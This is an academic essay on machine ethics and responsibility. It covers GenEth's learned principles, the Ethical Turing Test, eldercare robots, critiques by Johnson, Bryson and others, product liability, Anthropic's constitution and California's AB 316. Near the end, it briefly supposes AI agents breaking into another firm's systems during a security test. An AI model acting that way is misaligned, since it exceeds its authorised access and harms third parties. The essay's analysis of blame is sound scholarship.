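MedEthEx began with three duties that its makers had chosen. Anderson and Anderson (2014) present GenEth, a program that begins with no duties and can work in any field. An ethicist describes a case, names its ethically relevant features, estimates how much of each feature each action has and says which action is better. GenEth then infers a duty to maximise a feature, such as respect for autonomy, if the better action has more of it, or to minimise the feature if the worse action has more. It also detects a contradiction when two cases have the same estimates but opposite verdicts. An ethicist who stands by both verdicts must find another feature that separates the cases or use a finer scale.

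One example concerns a car that can take control from its driver. In the six training cases, the car should take over from someone speeding for no apparent reason, but not from someone speeding to take a passenger to a hospital. GenEth learned from these cases a principle that favours staying in lane, preventing collisions and harm to people, and keeping to the speed limit unless speeding might save a life.

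The published principle has a flaw, because two of its clauses can conflict. One makes an action better if it does more to keep the car in its lane, and the other if it does more to prevent harm to people, each regardless of what else is at stake. If a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control would have kept the car in it, then the car should take over under the first clause but not under the second. Anderson and Anderson admit that so few cases can't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle. An ethicist could easily add this case, but someone has to think of it before the car is on the road.

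To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminders to take medicine, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving, then compared the answers with GenEth's. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and a majority agreed with it on every dilemma.

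This is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 60% of the questions repeated cases from GenEth's training. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%. GenEth compares two actions at a time, so guessing would presumably have matched about half of the answers. Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to emphasise the ethical features more could improve the result. This might remove misunderstandings, but it could also steer ethicists towards the features GenEth uses to compare actions.

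The test suggests that a few ethicists from outside the project largely shared its verdicts on fairly simple dilemmas. They disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, although the Andersons had started with medicine because they expected agreement there. The test can't show that the verdicts are correct, or that a car would recognise a child in the road and score the situation properly.

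Later they used the method to control a robot. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes simulated and physical versions. The robot continually compares its possible actions, such as charging its battery or reminding someone to take medicine, and performs the one that its principle ranks highest. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) lists some of the features it considers, including honouring commitments, respecting autonomy and staying ready for use. The robot can explain a choice by stating how two options compared on these features and citing the principle. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who contributed to the 2019 reply to critics, noted that machines of this kind existed only as laboratory prototypes. Nobody had yet had to apply the Andersons' view of blame to a real injury.

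### What people can inspect

A stated principle would probably help after an accident. GenEth links each clause to the cases behind it, so investigators could find out whether an ethicist had given a bad verdict, the program had generalised too far from too few cases, or the machine had misread the situation. They would want to question different people for each fault. The Therac-25 investigators had no such record. A company that publishes its principle also lets outsiders look for mistakes like the one about the swerving driver, and it has little excuse if it never looked for them itself.

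Explicit principles can also be a security weakness. Winfield and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. Winfield argues in the 2019 paper that when a few lines contain all of a robot's ethics, they become a single point of vulnerability. A hacker who changed them would be to blame, but the maker might be too if it had left them unprotected.

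The Andersons would also let ethical machines act alone only in fields where ethicists agree about what is right, and leave other decisions to people. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues object in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) that deciding not to act is also a moral decision, and that such a ban gives up the machines' benefits, since driverless cars, for example, might prevent traffic accidents. The ban does have this drawback, but a person can still act when a machine may not act alone. MedEthEx can leave a hard case to the doctor, who then answers for the decision. This is much harder in a car, where a person may have less than a second to respond.

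The rule also depends on how much agreement counts as a consensus. In the Ethical Turing Test, at least one ethicist disagreed with the program in 11 of the 28 dilemmas. Anderson and Anderson treated a majority as a consensus and so counted all 28 as settled. If they had required unanimity, their own rule would have counted against letting a machine decide those 11. A company that wants to sell its robot has a reason to prefer the majority standard.

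### Ethicists and wrong scores

Such a company could also choose its ethicists. For MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues took the correct answers from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their own ethicist, whose views, they said, reflected a general consensus. In 2007 they acknowledged that they had assumed this consensus. This assumption hardly matters for a prototype, but a manufacturer could pick ethicists likely to approve of its product and present their verdicts as the view of the profession.

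One alternative is to ask the public. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts GenEth's reliance on experts with the Moral Machine, an MIT project that collects ordinary people's opinions on ethical dilemmas. A large crowd is harder to handpick than a few experts, but nobody can ask it to explain its judgments. The Andersons think that most people are far from ideal ethical reasoners and tend to favour themselves and their own group. An independent body could appoint the ethicists and publish their reasons and disagreements, which would address much of the worry about handpicking.

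The Andersons do not say whether the ethicists share the blame. GenEth's ethicists choose the features, the scores and the verdicts, so it seems natural to count them among the designers, which would make them responsible alongside the company under Wallach's rules. An ethicist who approved a cruel verdict could hardly excuse herself by saying she had only given advice. But she may have no say in where the company uses the machine or whether it tests the principle on enough cases, and the company should answer for those decisions.

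Wrong scores are a more ordinary danger. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, which describes a later program for a wider range of medical dilemmas, reports that it was difficult to turn doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy into something a computer can use. A small error can reverse a decision. Suppose a nurse using MedEthEx thinks the religious patient is merely frightened, so accepting his refusal gets +1 for autonomy instead of +2. The differences in favour of trying again become +4, +4 and −2, which meet the condition on harm, and the program advises her to challenge a decision she should respect. It would justify this advice with the same principle as before, and the justification would look just as good.

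Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher who also contributed to the 2019 paper, writes that when a machine behaves unethically because it reasoned badly about the facts, this is "obviously the responsibility of the designer". That seems right for a robot that relies on its own sensors. But in MedEthEx the user answers the questions that determine the scores, and in EthEl a doctor enters the figures for harm and benefit. If the questions were clear and the doctor was careless, much of the blame belongs to the doctor, whom the Andersons' phrase "designers and builders" leaves out. The designers are also to blame if they wrote confusing questions or never checked how often doctors got them wrong.

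## The charge that ethical machines excuse their makers, and how it stands in 2026

Moor, Wallach, Allen and the Andersons all expected people to answer for the ethical machines they hoped to build. Critics of the field doubt that this will happen once engineers and companies start calling machines moral. The critics make a claim about who ought to take the blame when an ethical machine does harm, which philosophers can debate without experiments. They also predict whom people will in fact blame, which experiments have to test. The founders could be right about who ought to take the blame and still be badly wrong about who will get it.

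### Johnson's landmine

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson argued that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. The Andersons included it in their own collection, as *Computer Systems* (2011), so they can't have thought it invalidated the field.

Johnson starts from a standard account on which an action requires five things: the agent has a mental state that includes an intention to act, the agent's body does something, the mental state causes that behavior, the behavior has an effect in the world, and the effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer. Computers plausibly meet the last four, since a computer's internal states may cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine. But Johnson holds that a computer has no mental states, and so no intention, and that freedom lies in the intention. For example, two men may have the same beliefs and desires about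 a woman and a gun within reach, yet only one decides to shoot.

Some defenders of machine agency point out that neural networks can also be unpredictable. Johnson replies that nobody can know whether this resembles human freedom. If that is right, nobody can know that it differs from human freedom either, which counts against Johnson's conclusion that computers can never be moral agents. In the 2019 reply to critics by Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas expects AI to have intentions and a kind of freedom compatible with determinism as soon as it reaches human-level intelligence.

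The rest of Johnson's case doesn't depend on this dispute. Suppose a landmine left over from a war kills a child. The people who designed it and the soldiers who buried it are long gone, and none of them meant to kill this child. But the mine didn't act alone, because its designers made it explode under pressure and the soldiers chose the field, and those choices explain the death. Johnson wants people to evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. The same goes for a program that infects computers with a worm and learns better methods as it spreads, until neither its designer nor its user knows how it works. Its designer still programmed how it learns, and releasing something one doesn't understand is risky.

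These examples, like Wallach and Allen's contract killer, are too easy, because people who make landmines and worms intend to harm somebody. But the point about risk also applies to a care robot built with good intentions, and the founders can give much the same answer to Matthias's responsibility gap.

Johnson and the Andersons, then, largely agree about who should answer for a machine, though Johnson's account is better because it includes the user. They disagree about the words to use for machines. Johnson thinks it dangerous to attribute independent agency to computers because doing so disconnects what computers do from the people who create and deploy them. People may then assume that technology develops according to its own logic and stop trying to steer it. Johnson offers no evidence for this prediction.

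Fabio Fossa, another philosopher who contributed to the 2019 reply, thinks that Johnson and Bryson oppose only machines that people regard as full, responsible moral agents. He thinks their arguments don't apply to "morally sensitive" tools, which carry out a task within moral limits that people set. He agrees with them that the words "agent" and "agency" encourage false expectations.

Much of the quarrel comes from the term "moral agent." Freedom to Tinker's *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats* defines a moral agent as something that society holds responsible for the changes it brings about. Under that definition, calling a robot a moral agent already shifts responsibility to it. Machine ethicists use the term for a machine that takes moral considerations into account, which doesn't shift any responsibility. But a newspaper reader or a juror is unlikely to know this technical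 definition.

### Bryson and the unstaffed station

Bryson (2010) argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that people should think of robots as servants they own. Because people decide what robots are for, either directly or by choosing how robots learn, responsibility should work as it does for any other tool. The operator is ordinarily at fault for damage, but the company that built the robot may be at fault if poor manufacturing caused a malfunction. Bryson objects to any talk of machines "taking ethical decisions", and cites Wallach and Allen's book in discussing claims that robots might behave more ethically than soldiers. Bryson compares blaming a robot for a killing to blaming the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison on a few bad privates and forgetting the commanders who created the conditions there.

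Bryson also gives the example of an unstaffed railway station. It works well most of the time, and its machines may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk could. But if a train fails to stop there at six on a Sunday morning, nobody apologises or finds the passengers a taxi to the airport. The company has reduced its responsibility from what a reasonable person could do to what a machine can do, and it also decides how much to spend on the machine.

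This is a good example of a company escaping its duties, but it counts against Bryson's explanation. Nobody thinks a ticket machine is a person or a moral agent. The passengers lose out because the company removed its staff, which it could do without humanising anything, so banning the phrase "artificial moral agent" would not help them.

Under Bryson's rule for tools, the operator is usually the one to blame, which is fair with a hammer. But a family that buys a care robot can't inspect what it learned before they bought it, and a maker could use the rule to blame them. In this case, the Andersons' phrase "designers and builders" refers to the people who had more control.

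### Whether a machine needs a moral role

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) prompted the 2019 reply. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins demand that machine ethicists justify the project before anyone sells its products. Their main distinction is between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in a morally charged situation, but its trainers make it safe without teaching it ethics. Corti, an AI system, uses the caller's speech and breathing during emergency calls to estimate whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the human operator decides what to do and keeps all the responsibility.

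Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject the argument that complex machines need ethics because nobody can predict them. People can restrict where such machines operate. AlphaGo's designers may have no idea what its next move will be, but this doesn't matter because the program can only play the board game Go. Where a machine might hurt someone, engineers should make it safe, as they do with lift doors and lawnmowers. Calling it moral invites people to believe that it cares about them, which may help the manufacturer sell it. They therefore propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

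Fossa replies that Corti proves little because it does only part of the operators' job. If a company automated the entire emergency service, the system would take over the operators' moral role whether or not anyone had given it ethics. He also argues that safety is not the same as morality. He imagines a patient, weak but of sound mind, who decides to stop eating. A robot that kept feeding her without injuring her would be safe, but many people would still think it was doing wrong.

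Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, turn this into a test. A machine may need ethics if it could do harm by failing to act, if it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or if safety conflicts with a value such as autonomy. Even then, it needs ethics only where handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Driverless cars pass this test, but toasters don't. This seems the better position, because plenty of machines would stay as simple as Corti, which is most of what van Wynsberghe and Robbins want, and companies would have to explain why no person could have decided.

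The roboticist Alan Winfield accepted more of the critique than his co-authors did. He agreed that explicit ethical agents were not inevitable, but he thought a moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop them commercially. If they ever became practical, he wanted public consultation first and stricter regulation than for other robots. He disagreed that ethical machines offer only extra safety. He argued that when a passer-by stops a distracted child from walking into a hole, the act is moral because of the intention behind it. Robots have no intentions, Winfield wrote, but their designers do, and an ethical robot is "an instantiation of those good intentions". He used this argument to defend the word "ethical", but it works at least as well for assigning blame, because designers who take credit for the good a robot does can hardly deny responsibility for the harm.

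### When a bad decision is not a defect

Lawyers have a more practical worry about product liability. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, argue that such liability works for machines whose designers have removed the option of doing wrong. A toaster that electrocutes its owner has malfunctioned, even if it also gives clever dietary advice. If the designers instead rely on the machine's own judgment, a bad decision does not prove that the machine was defective.

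Their example is a robot that cleans floors. Its manufacturer can't guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. The manufacturer could sell a simple version with a warning that someone must supervise it, and if that robot pushed a child, the blame would fall on the developers or the parents. Or it could sell a version that considers the consequences of its movements and generally avoids toddlers. The second version is probably safer, but if it did push a child, the court would have to ask whether the robot had a good excuse, much as it would ask about a person.

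Dyrkolbotn and colleagues predict a "liability gap" unless lawmakers make product liability much stricter, so that companies pay even when nobody can trace how the harm happened. They don't favour this remedy on its own, because it might discourage companies from building ethical machines and because a company that has to pay regardless has little reason to let outsiders examine what went wrong. They want new legal principles that address the machine's decisions directly.

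Under their definition, a machine is an explicit ethical agent only if some ethical theory partly predicts what it does and nobody can guarantee that it will always do right. Oddly, a manufacturer could therefore escape ordinary product liability partly because it can't guarantee its product's behavior. A court could avoid this by asking whether it was reasonable to sell a machine that makes such decisions, given what the manufacturer knew about how often the machine gets them wrong.

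The definition also excludes most of what the founders built. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues classify a machine as an implicit agent if it merely calculates the best total from a table of numbers, as the Andersons' Jeremy did. MedEthEx has a fixed answer for each of the 18 combinations of scores, so anyone can check in advance what it will advise. Ordinary product rules would presumably suit both programs, though the Andersons call their machines explicit agents.

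Formosa and Ryan think regulation can fill any gap. They mention a proposal to make everyone who uses a driverless car pay a tax or buy insurance that covers the people such cars injure. They concede that some victims will still want a particular person punished. A worse problem is that users would pay for the manufacturers' mistakes. The scheme would compensate injured people, but it also resembles the no-fault insurance that Wallach and Allen expected companies to lobby for.

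### Tracing the rules back to people

Hew gives the most direct answer to all of this in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015). He asks who supplied a machine's rules and, if it was another machine, who supplied that machine's rules, and so on. If every such chain ends with people outside the system, the machine deserves no praise or blame and those people hold all the responsibility. The chain is very short for a mousetrap and longer for a learning system, because a learning system changes its own behaviour, but a person still wrote the procedure by which it learns. The Andersons' programs follow algorithms imposed by people, so the programs too carry none of the responsibility, however well they perform.

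Adding more machines to the chain doesn't reduce the makers' responsibility either. Suppose a person starts a machine that builds another, which builds another, for a thousand generations. If responsibility shrank with each generation, a manufacturer could escape blame for a mousetrap by having a long enough series of machines assemble it. Hew replies to Matthias that people who choose to build or use an unpredictable machine take on responsibility for it.

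Hew makes a fairly good case that the machine is not to blame, but proposes as a procedure, without proving it, that people are fully to blame. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as when an engineer supplies a sensible rule, tests it thoroughly and still sees it fail in a freak accident. She should explain what happened, and her company may owe compensation, but she is to blame only if she could have known better. Hew also does not divide responsibility among the programmer, the company and the user, which is often what a court most needs to decide.

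### Whom people in fact blame

None of these arguments can refute the critics' prediction. Perhaps makers deserve the blame and the public will blame the robot anyway.

Some evidence suggests that people do blame robots. Formosa and Ryan cite a 2016 paper by Voiklis and colleagues for the finding that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when the robots clearly are not. Bryson recalls that when she worked on a humanoid robot in the 1990s, she was astonished at how many well-educated colleagues said it would be unethical to unplug it, though it didn't function at all. The anecdote shows how readily people sympathise with a machine, but not whom they would blame if it hurt somebody.

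This is not enough to support the critics' charge, because people could blame the robot and still blame the company just as much. Under Wallach's rule, one party's responsibility does not shrink just because another shares it, though the public may not think that way.

To test whether people excuse a company when its robot is described as ethical, researchers could describe the same accident to two groups and tell only one of them that the robot makes its own moral judgments. Both groups would then say how much the company is to blame and how much it should pay. The researchers would have to give both groups the same account of how much control the company had over the robot and how well it had tested it. Otherwise people might blame the company less because they reasonably inferred that it could not have prevented the accident.

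None of the four critiques reports an experiment of this kind, and Formosa and Ryan cite none when they discuss blame. Without the evidence that would decide the point, the prediction remains a plausible guess, as does Allen's opposite guess that the phrase "artificial moral agents" would make users more wary.

### Anthropic's constitution and California's AB 316

In 2019 Winfield could say that explicit ethical agents existed only in laboratories, but that is no longer a safe answer. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document describing the values and character it wants them to have. The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic mostly prefers to cultivate good judgment, which is close to what Wallach and Allen meant by functional morality. Claude also seems to fit the definition that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues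 give, because readers of the constitution can partly predict what Claude will do, and nobody can guarantee that it will always do right.

Anthropic describes itself in the constitution as ultimately responsible for Claude. Businesses that build products on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms when they accept Anthropic's policies. Anthropic also wants Claude to own up to its mistakes as a mature adult would. Bryson would surely dislike that, but Anthropic does not use it to excuse itself. The weakness is that Anthropic's description of itself as "ultimately responsible" does not specify what the company owes an injured person or who will decide.

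Anthropic also uses Claude to write and rank examples for training later versions. The chain Hew traces back to people now passes through a model, but it still reaches them because people approved the constitution and set up the training. Hew advised ethicists to watch for systems that rewrite their own rule-making until nothing of the human original remains. That prospect looks much less remote than it did in 2015, though even with such a system, somebody would have chosen to let the process run.

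California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It makes no exception for machines with ethical abilities. But it doesn't make defendants automatically liable. They may still argue that their system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The injured person may also still have to show that the product was defective or the company careless, so the law reduces the problem that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues raised but doesn't eliminate it.

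Foreseeability would also be central if, for example, a company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems during a security test and a state sued the company. The state could argue that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It is unclear whether AB 316 would apply, because the statute concerns harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff would be the state rather than the firm whose systems were broken into. Even so, the state would be using the agents' behaviour as evidence about the company, much as Johnson would.

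A company in this position can argue that it was not negligent because it took great care to give its AI good values. This is a better defense than telling a court that the AI is guilty, which the company is unlikely to do. AB 316 doesn't appear to rule this defense out, and sometimes it will be fair, because training that really makes a system less dangerous is a form of care. The court should then ask for more than a published list of good values. It should ask for what Moor wanted in 1979, evidence of how competent the system was and how anyone had established that.
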